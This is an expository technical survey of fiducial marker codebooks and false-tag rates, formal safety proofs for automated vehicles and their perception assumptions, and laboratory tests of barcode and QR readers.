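*y* = (*h*₄*X* + *h*₅*Y* + *h*₆) / (*h*₇*X* + *h*₈*Y* + *h*₉)

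Multiplying all nine numbers by the same factor doesn't change the formula's result, so only eight are independent, and four corners with two coordinates each are enough to determine them. The division produces perspective, which makes the far side of a tilted tag look shorter. The program can also use the nine numbers, the camera's focal length and the tag's printed size to calculate the tag's distance and orientation. The formula assumes that the tag is flat, so a tag on curled paper gives slightly wrong positions.

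The program now knows where the centre of each cell lies in the image and has to classify it as black or white. A single threshold would fail in uneven light, as it did on the shadowed conveyor belt. But every tag has a border whose colours are known in advance. The program samples the white part of the border and fits the model

*I*(*x*, *y*) = *Ax* + *Bxy* + *Cy* + *D*,

which predicts how bright white would be at any point on the tag. It fits a second model to the black part and sets the threshold at each cell halfway between the two predictions. Suppose white falls from 200 on the sunny side of a tag to 80 on the shaded side, while black falls from 40 to 16. The threshold then falls from 120 to 48, and the program reads both sides correctly, although shaded white is darker than the threshold in the sun. The model assumes that light changes smoothly across the tag. The sharp edge of a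 shadow running through the middle does not fit it.

The resulting bits form the payload. The program compares the payload with a list of valid codewords, called the codebook, and accepts the nearest codeword if the two differ in no more than a chosen number of bits. Both extra shapes in the sample image failed this last test.

### Building the codebook

The Hamming distance between two bit strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. If all codewords are at least *d* apart, a reader can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down, because the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other codeword.

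Olson builds the codebook as a lexicode. A program goes through all possible strings in numerical order and keeps each one that is at least *d* away from every string it has already kept. With five bits and *d* = 3, it keeps 00000, 00111, 11001, and 11110. This greedy method often comes close to the largest possible codebook. Olson labels families by payload length and minimum distance, so 36h10 has 36 bits and a minimum distance of 10.

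A square tag's border looks the same after a quarter turn, so the detector cannot determine from the border which side is the top. Turning the tag changes the order in which its bits are read, and the new order might match another tag. Olson's program tests each new string in all four rotations and rejects it if any of them comes too close to a codeword. In the 36h10 family, a reader that corrects two bits can mistake one tag for another only after getting at least eight bits wrong.

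The program also rejects simple patterns, such as the plain black square that a payload of 36 zeros would produce, because windows, switches and screens look like them. Olson measures complexity by the number of rectangles needed to draw the pattern. A solid square needs one, and a white stripe on black needs two. A typical codebook leaves out anything that needs fewer than ten. The program also starts at an arbitrary number and advances in steps of a large prime, because counting up from zero would favour strings that begin with many zeros. This method fits in fewer codewords.

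A larger Hamming distance also means fewer tags. The 36h10 family, with a distance of 10, has 2,221 codewords, while a 36-bit family with a distance of 15 has only 27. For a tag of the same size, using fewer bits would make the cells larger and readable from farther away, but the border takes up space too, which limits the gain. A 16-bit tag is eight cells wide and a 36-bit tag is ten, so the smaller payload extends the range by only about 25%.

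### AprilTag 2 and 3

In *AprilTag 2*, Wang and Olson kept the original AprilTag codes but replaced the search for four-sided shapes. They had learned that most users rejected any tag with a wrong bit, and they knew of none who accepted more than two wrong bits. Partly covered tags usually have wrong bits, so finding them was of little use.

The new detector first turns the image black and white. It divides the image into tiles of 4 by 4 pixels and sets each threshold halfway between the darkest and brightest values in the surrounding tiles. It ignores areas where the contrast is too low. It then traces the boundary between each connected black region and each white region next to it, tries to fit four straight sides to the boundary, and discards poor fits and shapes with implausible corner angles. On a collection of 421,049 photographs without tags, the old detector produced about 121 candidates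 per image and the new one about 32.

Limiting correction to two bits also made decoding faster, because the program can list every string within two bits of a codeword in advance and look up each payload in that list rather than compare the payload with every codeword.

*Flexible Layouts for Fiducial Tags*, by Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson, introduced AprilTag 3, which lets users place data bits outside the border as well as inside it. The resulting 41h12 family has 2,115 tags, each nine cells wide, while the older 36h11 family has 587, each ten cells wide, even though 41h12 has a larger minimum distance. Users can also make round tags, or leave a hole in the middle for a smaller tag, so that a drone can follow the large tag from far away and the small one as it lands. Counting rectangles did not suit all these layouts equally well, so Krogius and colleagues instead count the places where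 a black cell touches a white one, because neighbouring points on real objects tend to have similar brightness. *AprilTag 3*, AprilRobotics' software repository, was still receiving updates in August 2026 and recommends 41h12 for the vast majority of uses.

### How often clutter passes for a tag

Suppose the detector finds a four-sided shape that is not a tag, and suppose its *n* payload bits are random, like coin tosses. All 2ⁿ strings are then equally likely, so the chance of a false positive is the share of strings that the reader accepts. If the codebook has *M* codewords and the reader corrects up to *t* bits, it accepts

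1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + … (up to *t* wrong bits)

strings for each codeword. None of these sets overlap, because the codewords are too far apart. The probability is therefore

*p* = *M* × (accepted strings per codeword) / 2ⁿ.

The 36h10 tag family has *M* = 2,221 codewords, so without error correction a random 36-bit string matches one with probability *p* = 2,221 / 2³⁶, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. If the reader corrects up to two bit errors, it accepts 1 + 36 + 630 = 667 strings per codeword, and *p* rises to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The values in Olson's printed table are about a third as large, which would correspond to a codebook of roughly 767 codewords.

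A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each with 100 false candidates, produces 3,000 candidates a second. That is close to the old detector's average on the photographs. The probabilities then translate into these average times between false tags:

| Family | Codewords | No correction | Two bits corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36h10 | 2,221 | 2.9 hours | 15 seconds |
| 36h11 | 587 | 11 hours | 59 seconds |
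| 41h12 | 2,115 | 4 days | 7 minutes |
| 21h7 (small round tag) | 38 | 18 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

These figures don't account for rotation. The detector tries each payload in all four rotations, which gives a random string four chances to match, so every time in the table should be divided by four. For 36h10, the result is about 43 minutes without correction and 4 seconds with two bits corrected. Wang and Olson also leave out rotations when they calculate a theoretical rate for 36h11, but the rate they measured was still lower than the theoretical one.

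A site can reduce the rate of false tags by shortening its codebook. If a warehouse has put up only 20 tags from the 36h10 family, its program can reject the other 2,201 codewords. False tags then become about 111 times rarer, and the time between them grows from 15 seconds to nearly half an hour.

Another option is to accept a tag only if it appears in two consecutive pictures. With two bits corrected, the chance that the next picture also contains a false tag with the same number is about one in a million, if the two pictures are independent. A false pair like this would occur about once in six months, or once in 12 days with all four rotations counted in both pictures. Requiring the tag to appear in nearly the same place in both pictures would make the test stricter.

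Independence is a strong assumption, though. A window grille that resembles a tag will still resemble it a thirtieth of a second later, and a parked robot could detect the same false tag for hours. Wang and Olson found that noisy areas of the image were the most likely to produce false tags. Requiring agreement helps a great deal if the noise comes from the camera's sensor, because that noise changes with every picture, but patterns from gravel or leaves may persist. Requiring agreement also misses some real tags. A reader that finds a tag in 95% of pictures finds it in two consecutive ones only about 90% of the time if the misses are independent.

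### What is specified and what is modelled

A codebook is a finite list, so a computer can verify its minimum distance by comparing every pair of codewords in every rotation. For 36h10, this takes about ten million comparisons, which prove that the reader will report the right number if it gets at most two bits of a tag wrong.

The picture determines whether the reader gets at most two bits wrong. If it misreads each bit independently with a probability of 1%, it fails to read about 0.6% of tags and reports the wrong tag less than once in ten billion readings. But bits near each other tend to fail together. A reflection or a strip of tape can cover a third of the payload, and then this calculation no longer applies. The most likely result is still a no-read, since few strings are close to a codeword, but the proof does not give a rate for it.

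The false-positive calculation also depends on a model of clutter. It treats bits read from the background as coin tosses, but Olson's test photographs showed that bits from real scenes are not that random. It also assumes a certain number of candidates per picture, which depends on the site and would be higher near a wall of square tiles. The calculation does not cover a valid tag that someone puts in the wrong place.

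Researchers have used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, to rule out mistakes in software that implements an error-correcting code. In *Verified Erasure Correction in Coq with MathComp and VST*, Cohen, Wang and Appel (2022) proved that a Reed–Solomon program written in C restores lost network packets correctly. People had used the program for more than 25 years, and comments in it showed that its programmers did not fully trust some parts. The program solved a system of equations without swapping rows, a shortcut that fails if a zero turns up in the wrong place. Cohen and colleagues proved that this cannot happen for the equations the program solves. They also found and fixed a latent bug.

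Their proof covers only losses at known positions, because the positions of missing packets in a network are known. A QR reader usually has to locate the wrong bytes as well as correct them. *Understanding binary-Goppa decoding* gives a proof for a Reed–Solomon decoder that does both, and a library of machine-checked proofs covers the theory of Reed–Solomon codes and several other families. A verified decoder for QR codes therefore looks feasible with existing methods. It would still receive its bytes from a program that classifies cells as dark or light, and proving that program correct would require a precise definition of a readable picture.

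## Proofs about automated vehicles on equipped roads

The first researchers to prove properties of automated highways did not define precisely what makes a picture readable, which is hard to do. They assumed that each car would get the information it needed from roadside equipment, range sensors and radio, and asked whether the cars would then behave correctly. More recent proofs include the camera, mostly for flat targets of exactly known shape.

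### Three manoeuvres for a platoon

In *The Design of Platoon Maneuver Protocols for IVHS*, Hsu, Eskafi and colleagues (1991) designed controllers for a highway on which automated cars travel in platoons of up to twenty. Cars in a platoon keep about 1 metre apart, and a platoon of twenty stays about 60 metres behind the one ahead. The researchers worked at Berkeley within PATH, a Californian research programme that later took part in the 1997 San Diego demonstration of automated driving.

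A central computer gives each car a path and sets a target speed and platoon size for every section of road. In each car, a planning program arranges manoeuvres with neighbouring cars by radio, and a lower-level program controls the throttle, brakes and steering. The proof covers only the planning program, which needs three manoeuvres.

In a merge, the leader of the rear platoon sends the front platoon's leader a request to join. The front leader accepts if it isn't busy and the combined platoon would not exceed the target size. In a split, one platoon becomes two at the request of its leader or a follower. Only a car travelling alone may change lanes, so a car in the middle of a platoon first needs two splits.

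Changing lanes takes the most negotiation, because a car two lanes away may be heading for the same gap. A sideways sensor with a range of about 30 metres covers the adjacent lane and the one beyond it. If it detects a vehicle in the adjacent lane, the car sends a request for the platoon there to make room or direct it to a place to move in. If only the far lane is occupied, the car sends a request for the platoon there to stay out of the gap. If both lanes appear empty, the car moves over at once.

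Each car also needs its highway, lane and section numbers to follow its path. Hsu and colleagues allow the roadside to broadcast these numbers, the car to sense them from roadside markers, or an on-board navigation system to compute them. The planning program receives the same numbers in each case, so its design does not depend on how the car perceives the road. The numbers give only a coarse position, since a section is 50 to 500 metres long.

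### What the COSPAN check covered

Hsu and colleagues wrote each car's part in each manoeuvre as a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. In a merge, the rear leader's machine starts idle, checks the range sensor, marks its car as busy, sends a request and waits. If the request is accepted, it orders the car to accelerate and then confirms the merge. If the request is refused, it clears the busy mark and returns to idle.

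COSPAN, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, explores every combination of states that a set of such machines can reach. The user adds a monitor, another machine that describes acceptable behaviour, and COSPAN determines whether any sequence of events violates it. The monitor for merging requires that every request gets an answer and that the cars then become free for the next request.

COSPAN accepts only closed systems, which receive no input from outside, so the team also had to write machines for the cars' surroundings. These machines are very simple. The forward range sensor has two states and outputs "car ahead" or "no car ahead" at random, which means that COSPAN checks both outputs at every step, however unlikely either may be. The road sensor outputs "match" if the car has reached the section where its path requires a lane change, and "no match" otherwise. Another machine outputs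 whether the car is in the correct lane.

The merge check reached 80 combinations of states. The checks that included the road sensor each followed more than ten million transitions. The full design has 40 machines, 27 of which represent the surroundings, and about 500,000 reachable states.

COSPAN confirmed that a platoon never commits to two manoeuvres at once. It tried both outputs of every sensor, so the result holds for any combination of sensor readings. But this is much weaker than a proof that cars don't collide, because the model doesn't separately record whether a car is really there and so can't distinguish a correct reading from a wrong one. If a lone car's sideways sensor misses a car in the adjacent lane, the lone car moves over at once and hits it, yet every property that COSPAN checked still holds.

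A misread roadside marker causes a similar problem. The car may change lanes in the wrong section and miss its exit. The monitors don't detect this because they check the order of commands, not where the car ends up.

The model also assumes perfect radio communication and does not represent how long anything takes. Hsu and colleagues left vehicle failures and obstacles to future work. They contrasted their project, where the hard part was coordinating many cars on the highway, with research on autonomous vehicles, which concentrated on recognition because it dealt with unstructured surroundings.

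### Entry gates and broken-down cars

*Formal Specification and Verification of the Entry and Exit Maneuvers* (Sachs and Varaiya, 1996) models the entrance to an automated lane. Drivers move into a transition lane, pass a check-in point, hand over control and stop at a light. When a roadside sensor detects a large enough gap in the automated lane, the light turns green. The sensor also sends the waiting car the size of the gap and the distance to markers at the gate.

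Sachs and Varaiya used COSPAN to verify that every car requesting entry eventually enters and that no entering car collides with one already in the lane. They call this verification limited because it leaves out continuous motion. It can show that events happen in a safe order, with a gap reported before a car moves over, but not that the gap was long enough for the cars' actual speeds or that the roadside sensor reported it correctly.

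The check was still useful because it exposed several deadlocks, in which cars wait for each other forever. Some arose from sequences of events so complex that simulation could have missed them. The final version covered a leader with two followers and gaps for up to three cars. Sachs and Varaiya proposed an induction argument to extend the result to any number of followers.

*Towards a Fault Tolerant AHS Design Part II* (Godbole, Lygeros and colleagues, 1996) added procedures for cars that break down. For example, a car that can no longer lead a platoon follows a healthy car off the highway. If a car has no brakes, the car in front slows gently, lets the faulty car run into it from behind and then brakes to slow both cars.

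The full controller has about 5 × 10²⁰ states, too many to explore, so Godbole and colleagues checked the manoeuvres separately and then in combination. The largest check they list, for the escorted exit, reached 466,808 states in just under five minutes. They conclude that if the highway has only one fault, the faulty car either stops or leaves, and all the others return to normal operation. They extend this to several faults far enough apart not to involve the same helpers.

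An earlier proposal had set a stricter standard, under which no three faults close together could lead to a high-speed collision. Godbole and colleagues found counterexamples showing that no design could meet it.

The proof assumes that faults are detected, although the faults it considers include sensor failures. A sensor that stops sending data is easy to detect, but a dirty one that keeps reporting an empty lane may appear to be working. The proof doesn't cover the car until something detects the fault. The regress objection applies here too, because the fault detector now has to solve the perception problem.

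### A car and a traffic light

The Berkeley models contain no distances or speeds, so they cannot show that a car stops in time. In *Safe Intersections* (2011), Loos and Platzer used a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. They had already proved with Nistor that a set of control rules prevents collisions among any number of cars on a highway with any number of lanes. Their intersection model begins with one car and one traffic light.

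Let the car be at position *x* with speed *v*, and the light at position *x*ₗ. The car can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *B*. At least once every *ε* seconds, the car learns the light's colour and the light learns the car's position and speed. The car may accelerate if the light is green or already behind it. Otherwise it must brake or remain stopped. The light may turn yellow at any time, but it may turn red only if the car has passed or if

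*x*ₗ > *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *vε*).

The term *v*²/(2*B*) is the car's braking distance at its present speed. The last term covers the worst case, in which the car accelerates as hard as it can for *ε* seconds before it registers that the light is yellow. This term includes the distance covered in that time and the extra braking distance at the higher speed.

Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5. If updates arrive every half second, the light may turn red only while the car is more than 33.4 metres away or has passed it. With ten updates a second, the distance falls to 24.6 metres.

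The theorem assumes that if the light is red at the start, the car either has passed it or still has room to stop. If the car and the light then follow the rules, the car will never be in the intersection while its light is red.

A second theorem covers two crossing lanes with one car on each. At least one of the two lights is always red and neither car enters on red, so the cars cannot collide. In the proof checker KeYmaera, the first theorem took nine human steps, while the second took 821 in a proof of about 440,000 nodes.

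Both theorems depend on these assumptions:

- updates arrive on time in both directions;
- the colour, position and speed in them are accurate;
- cars and intersections are points, with no length or width;
- acceleration and braking take effect instantly, at the strengths in the model;
- each lane has only one car.

The model treats cars as points, so a car's light may turn red and the crossing light green as soon as the car's position is past the light, even if the back of a real car would still be in the way. Loos and Platzer suggest adding a constant buffer to account for the size of the car or the width of the lane.

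They also suggest handling sensor errors with upper and lower bounds. For example, if the reported position can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the light can add 2 metres to the required distance and treat the car as gone only once its reported position is more than 2 metres past.

No such margin exists for the light's colour. A car that receives "green" when the light is red may accelerate into the intersection. The theorem therefore depends on the car recognising the signal correctly, but does not specify how. A camera would have to find the right lamp in glare or fog, or among a row of shop lights. With vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) radio, the light can send its colour in a message with an error check, and an engineer can calculate how often random errors would pass that check.

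Radio messages can arrive late, but the rules let a car brake at any time, so a car can treat *ε* seconds without a message as a red light. The traffic light would have to stay yellow until it received a message from the approaching car. These precautions deal with missing messages, but not with a light that transmits the wrong colour.

### Certified positions from a known shape

Standards fix the shape of runway markings, and a formula like the one for AprilTag corners can predict where each part of a marking will appear in an image. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses such a formula to check a learned controller that lands an aircraft by camera. It writes the formula as a neural network with weights set by hand and connects it to the controller's network. Existing verification programs can then check the aircraft's movements by analyzing the combined network. The results hold for the images that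 the formula predicts, so their validity for a real landing depends on how closely the camera's images match those predictions.

Later work tries to bound the error in the position and orientation, together called the pose, that a program calculates from an image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, did this for runways. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extended the approach to other flat objects, such as traffic signs. They train a network on images from the geometric formula and test it on a regular grid of poses. If the largest error on the grid is *E*, they bound the error at every pose in the region by

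(*δ* + *η*)(*L*₁*L*₂ + 1) + *E*.

Here *η* is the grid spacing, and *δ* is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. *L*₁ limits how quickly the image changes with the pose, and *L*₂ limits how quickly the network's output changes with the image. If *n* pixels are wrong, whether scattered or clustered, the bound grows by *L*₂√*n*. A large obstruction or a general change in lighting can corrupt more pixels than permitted.

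The guarantee is incomplete because Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate *δ* from a sample of poses, which could miss two distant poses that look identical. The proof also seems to have a gap. It requires a finite *L*₁, but the images are purely black and white, so a pixel can flip after an arbitrarily small movement, which no finite *L*₁ allows. Adding a term for flipped pixels, similar to the one for noise, would probably repair the proof but loosen the bound.

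Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, avoid this difficulty by calculating a set of possible poses instead of a single estimate. Their program works in four steps:

1. Divide all the poses that the camera might have into boxes.
2. For each box, calculate every pixel that the target could light up from any pose inside it.
3. When a real image arrives, discard the boxes that cannot explain it within the permitted amount of noise.
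4. Use the corners of the target to rule out more poses in the remaining boxes.

Steps 1 and 2 take place in advance. Every approximation makes the set larger, so the true pose must be in it if the assumptions hold. The method assumes that the target is clearly visible and that noise doesn't remove any pixels along its edges. Snow on one edge of a sign would break the second assumption.

The set contained the true pose in all 100 simulated landings and in all 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign. The real images came from an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Alone, 138 successes rule out only failure rates above about 2%, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. Each calculation took 2 to 3.5 seconds on average, which is slow for a moving vehicle.

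The sets were also less precise than they may appear. With the runway number 30 as the target, the average set filled only 0.16% of the space of possible poses, but that space has six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation. A set of that size, narrowed equally in every dimension, would still cover about a third of the range in each. Ladner and colleagues found that the sets were tighter when the camera was near the target.

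Their experiments used runway markings and a road sign, but a fiducial marker also fits their definition of a target because it is flat and consists of polygons of known size. The code inside an AprilTag could help, since it shows which way up the tag is and distinguishes it from other square objects. Ladner and colleagues mention QR codes as landmarks for finding a robot's general location, but note that the robot's exact position relative to the code remains unknown. Calculating a certified set from the code's outline seems like a natural next step.

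### Perception contracts

Worn lane markings have no exact shape, and a learned detector may use any part of the image. A perception contract can still bound the detector's errors by specifying the set of outputs allowed for each true state of the vehicle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* requires that the detector's actual outputs stay within these sets, and that the vehicle remain in its safe region whichever allowed output the controller receives.

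For example, a centred car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side in a 3.5-metre lane. Suppose the contract limits the detector's error to 0.3 metres and the controller keeps the measured offset below 0.4 metres. The true offset then stays below 0.7 metres, so the car stays in its lane. If rain raises the error to 0.5 metres, the offset can reach 0.9 metres and the proof no longer applies.

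Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove that a vehicle stays safe if its perception system satisfies the contract. They check that condition only against recorded inputs and outputs. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) compares this approach to assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove one part of a system on a stated assumption about another. The contract specifies exactly which errors testers should look for, but tests in dry weather cannot confirm that it holds in rain.

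Research on aircraft that taxi by camera uses similar substitutes for the detector. One method records how often the detector confuses one position with another and puts those frequencies into a probabilistic model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier approach for replacing the vision system with a simpler approximation without a formal guarantee linking real perception errors to safety. Measured frequencies have a related weakness because they describe only the conditions under which they were measured.

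### Which assumption carries the perception

Proofs still commonly leave out perception. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a verified safety function that monitors a robot and can intervene. The proof covers the function's internal logic but not perception errors or late messages. According to the paper, a robot may also stop in a dangerous place. The table lists what each of the main vehicle proofs establishes and what someone would still have to confirm about perception before relying on it for safety.

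| Proof | Result | Perception left to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | A platoon makes one manoeuvre at a time | A lane that the sensor reports as empty is empty |
| Sachs and Varaiya | Cars enter in a safe order of events | The roadside sensor reports only real gaps |
| Godbole and colleagues | A faulty car stops or leaves | Something detects the fault, even in a sensor |
| Loos and Platzer | Cars never enter on red | Colour, position and speed are correct |
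| Ladner and colleagues | The true pose is in the calculated set | The target is visible and noise is within its limit |
| *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* | The vehicle stays in its safe region | The detector's errors stay within the contract |

Engineers could combine some of these results by using a certified pose from a roadside marker to bound the car's position error. The traffic light could add that bound to the stopping distance it uses, and the car could receive the light's colour by radio. The remaining assumptions would mostly concern the marker, the radio and the brakes, which people can inspect or measure.

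Such a combination would still cover only cars that take part in the protocol. The highway and intersection models contain no pedestrians or fallen boxes, so proofs about these models cannot establish that a car avoids either.

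## Laboratory tests of barcode and marker readers

Several proofs about equipped roads assume that a car receives the right position or signal colour. Laboratory tests can measure how often a reader returns the right value, but only under the conditions the testers choose.

### 94 million characters

An often-quoted error rate for Data Matrix codes is one wrong character in 612.9 million. It comes from Ohio University's *Datamatrix and PDF417 data integrity test* (1993), part of a US Army project on identifying ammunition automatically. The test compared Data Matrix with PDF417, which stacks short rows of bars. Code 39, an older code with a single row of bars, served as a reference.

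For each code, the team printed 1,080 symbols on white labels and mounted them on flat or curved plastic sheets. Data Matrix and PDF417 symbols held 50 to 350 characters, and Code 39 symbols held 15 to 25. A robot loaded the sheets onto scanning stations, which used fixed cameras for Data Matrix and fixed laser scanners for the other two codes. According to Ohio University, the stations read each symbol 288 times and logged misreads and no-reads separately. The equipment decoded over 94 million characters, with no errors for Data Matrix or PDF417 and eleven for Code 39.

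A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. Suppose each character has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability of reading *n* characters without an error is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

The 95% upper bound is the error rate *p* at which a test of *n* characters has a 5% chance of producing no errors. That happens when *np* is about 3.0, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Each of the two error-free codes had about 31.4 million characters, which gives a bound of about one error in 10.5 million characters. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time.

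Ohio University labels the other end of the published interval, one error in 612.9 million characters, the best case. At that rate, *np* is 0.051 and a test of this size would have a 95% chance of producing no errors. The chance would be even greater at one in a trillion, so an error-free test can't establish a lower limit on the error rate. Nobody observed the best-case rate, and the team would have had to decode nearly 20 times as many characters to expect even one error at that rate.

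The description of the Code 39 test is inconsistent. If 1,080 symbols of at most 25 characters were each read 288 times, the test covered at most 7.8 million characters, but the total and the published rates both imply about 31 million. The team must have read these symbols more often than stated or used more of them.

### From characters to labels

A single wrong character makes the whole label wrong, so users need to know the error rate per label. If character errors were independent, an upper bound of one error in 10.5 million characters would mean at most one misread in 210,000 labels of 50 characters, or one in 30,000 labels of 350.

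Character errors in a Data Matrix code are not independent. When a reader repairs a damaged symbol to the wrong message, several characters can change at once, so it makes more sense to count whole reads. The 1,080 Data Matrix symbols were each read 288 times, for a total of 311,040 reads. There were no misreads, which gives an upper bound on the misread rate of about one in 104,000.

Even this assumes that each read is an independent trial, although the same reader scanned the same label many times from a fixed position. If a printing fault makes a label misread every time, only the number of different labels matters. With 1,080 labels, the bound is one faulty label in 360. The white streaks on the Emory wristbands were a fault in the label itself, so more scans of well-printed labels would not have revealed it.

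The choice of unit also matters in Ohio University's *Code 16K and Code 49 Data Integrity Test*. A robot presented four laser scanners with symbols on surfaces shaped like wristbands, pill bottles, test tubes and flat packages. The scanners made 23 errors in 69 million characters, 21 of them in UPC-A. The table gives results from both tests, with the number of characters per code calculated from the published rates.

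| Code | Characters | Errors | Worst case (95%) | Best case (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Matrix | 31.4 million | 0 | 1 in 10.5 million | 1 in 612.9 million |
| PDF417 | 31.4 million | 0 | 1 in 10.5 million | 1 in 612.4 million |
| Code 39 (1993 test) | 31 million | 11 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Code 128 | 13 million | 1 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 37 million |
| UPC-A | 12 million | 21 | 1 in 394,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

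UPC-A had about one error per 570,000 characters. The team recorded an error whenever the decoded data did not match the symbol, and each UPC-A symbol has 12 digits, so this is roughly one wrong product number in 47,000 reads. Easily confused digits such as 1 and 7 may explain part of the difference from the other codes.

The error rate in the Code 128 row matches the range that laboratory staff expected before the Emory study. If their expectation came from that row, it rested on a single observed error. The row also gives the rate per character, so the expected rate for a ten-digit patient number should have been up to ten times higher.

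The Ohio tests measured how well the codes and decoders worked under uniform conditions. The scanners stayed at fixed stations, and nobody tried to alter or swap a label. The results give little evidence of how well the codes and decoders work with worn or dirty labels, or with handheld scanners.

### False tags in ordinary photographs

A marker reader also has to ignore everything that isn't a marker. Olson used the 180,829 photographs without tags to test whether rejecting simple patterns reduces false positives. He generated ten versions of an AprilTag family with 25 bits and a minimum Hamming distance of 9. The first version allowed patterns that could be drawn with a single rectangle, and the last allowed only patterns that needed at least ten. The false-positive rate fell below the rate expected if each bit were a coin toss only once the required minimum exceeded eight rectangles.

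Olson tested the codes of older marker systems on the same photographs. The worst was a 4,096-marker code from ARToolkitPlus, a successor to ARToolKit. Some of that code's markers differ in only two bits. ARTag was second worst. The 36h10 AprilTag family did better than both, although it has more markers than ARTag. A second ARToolkitPlus code did about as well as 36h10, but it had the advantage of having only 512 markers.

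Even if a code had produced no false tags in all 180,829 photographs, the zero-error calculation would give an upper bound on its false-tag rate of one in about 60,000 photographs. A camera running at 30 pictures a second takes that many in 34 minutes. The photographs came from many indoor and outdoor places, so the average rate may not apply to a warehouse full of grilles and square labels.

### Range and viewing angle

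Olson measured accuracy on 400-by-400-pixel images of a virtual scene, generated with a ray tracer so that the exact position of each tag was known. With the tag facing the camera, the AprilTag detector worked reliably up to 50 metres, while ARToolkitPlus detected fewer than half the tags at about 25 metres. When Olson kept the distance fixed and turned the tag away from the camera, both detectors became less accurate and missed more tags, but AprilTag worked over a wider range of angles.

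The 50-metre range depends on a large tag. With the simulated camera's focal length of 400 pixels, one pixel covers 12.5 centimetres at that distance. A tag ten cells wide would have to be at least 1.25 metres across for each cell to fill a pixel. Olson expects lower performance in practice because of noise, uneven light, lens distortion and tags that aren't flat.

*BlobBoards* (Pritts, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports physical tests of small printed markers at distances of 1 to 3 metres. The researchers turned the panel through angles up to edge-on while a motion-capture system recorded the markers' true positions. The current AprilTag detector found 74% of all markers and 69% of those 4 centimetres wide. ArUco, another common family of square markers, had rates of 58% and 45%. The tests included very steep angles, so these rates are lower than a site would get if its vehicles approached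 markers head-on.

### Two codes on one package

Shops are moving from linear barcodes to QR and Data Matrix codes, which can also hold expiry dates and batch numbers. GS1 (2026) requires products in open supply chains to carry both kinds of code until all retailers can scan the new ones. Printing both takes up more space, so GS1 wanted to know whether the linear code could be shorter.

In the tests for GS1's *2D in Retail* (2025), a robot at the University of Memphis moved 32 cards, each with both kinds of code, over five supermarket scanners. It varied the speed (from 150 to 1,200 millimetres per second), distance and angle, and repeated each test ten times. Depending on speed, the scanners read 89% to 98% of full-height linear codes. They read 82% to 93% of codes that had lost 60% of their height, but only 48% to 60% of codes that had lost 90%.

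A scanner needs only one clear path across all the bars. Taller bars provide more paths, so if a reflection or scratch spoils one, another may still work. Motion blur does little harm along the bars but merges neighbouring bars when it runs across them. At the highest speed, the scanners read only 16% of the shortest codes when the bars were as narrow as the standard allows and the card was turned by 45 degrees.

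GS1 concluded that cutting a linear barcode's height by 60% could still allow 40 items a minute, its benchmark for checkouts. Smaller differences in the results mean little. Only three cards had a full-height linear code, and codes shortened by 10% did better than those at most speeds.

These read rates mainly measure how often the scanner returns no result, which a cashier can fix by scanning the item again. GS1 did not test curved packages and expects people to move items differently from a robot, so it recommended trials in shops.

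By April 2025 Tesco was already running a trial in a few shops, with a QR code replacing the linear barcode on 12 own-brand lines, according to Food and Drink Technology's *Tesco in bid to reshape UK Retail with early trials* (2025). GS1 UK's *Every second counts* (2026) reports that paper labels scanned best and shiny, flexible wrapping scanned worst, partly because of reflections and partly because the product showed through. Tesco printed larger codes on packaging that was hard to scan.

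In factories, instruments that grade printed codes to the ISO standard check only samples, so with a check every 30 minutes, half an hour of bad codes can leave the site. Equipment that checks every code can stop the line as soon as it finds a bad one, but it does not yet apply the ISO grades.

### The smallest readable code

Vees (2025), in *The Relationship of 2D Barcode Size and its Ability to Decode*, looked for the smallest QR code that a verifier (an instrument for grading printed codes) could read. The reported minimum sizes ranged from 4 millimetres for a code 21 cells wide to 9 millimetres for one 49 cells wide. Both codes have cells about 0.19 millimetres wide.

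That is about half the minimum that GS1 allows at checkouts. GS1's earlier robot tests supported keeping that minimum at 0.396 millimetres per cell, which makes a 21-cell code at least 8.3 millimetres wide. The verifier has controlled lighting and a small field of view, while a checkout scanner must read a moving package. The smallest readable size therefore depends on the reader and setting as well as the code.

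Two of Vees's other results need careful interpretation. Larger codes often got worse grades, but they filled the verifier's view, where a scratch on the lens looked like damage to the finder pattern. Handwritten numbers also ran into some of the blank margins. Codes from an online generator remained readable at smaller scales than codes from Adobe InDesign, a page-layout program, but the scales were percentages of different starting sizes. The smallest InDesign code, at 14% of its original size, still passed and was only about 3.1 millimetres wide.

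### Blur, darkness and covered markers

Classical detectors, which rely entirely on hand-defined rules, can fail abruptly when a picture doesn't meet their assumptions. When Pritts and colleagues digitally covered 10% of each marker, starting from a corner, AprilTag's detection rate fell from 74% to 11% and ArUco's from 58% to 23%. With 20% covered, AprilTag found nothing. The cover always crossed the border, which these detectors need to find a marker, so dirt in the middle of a tag might do less harm.

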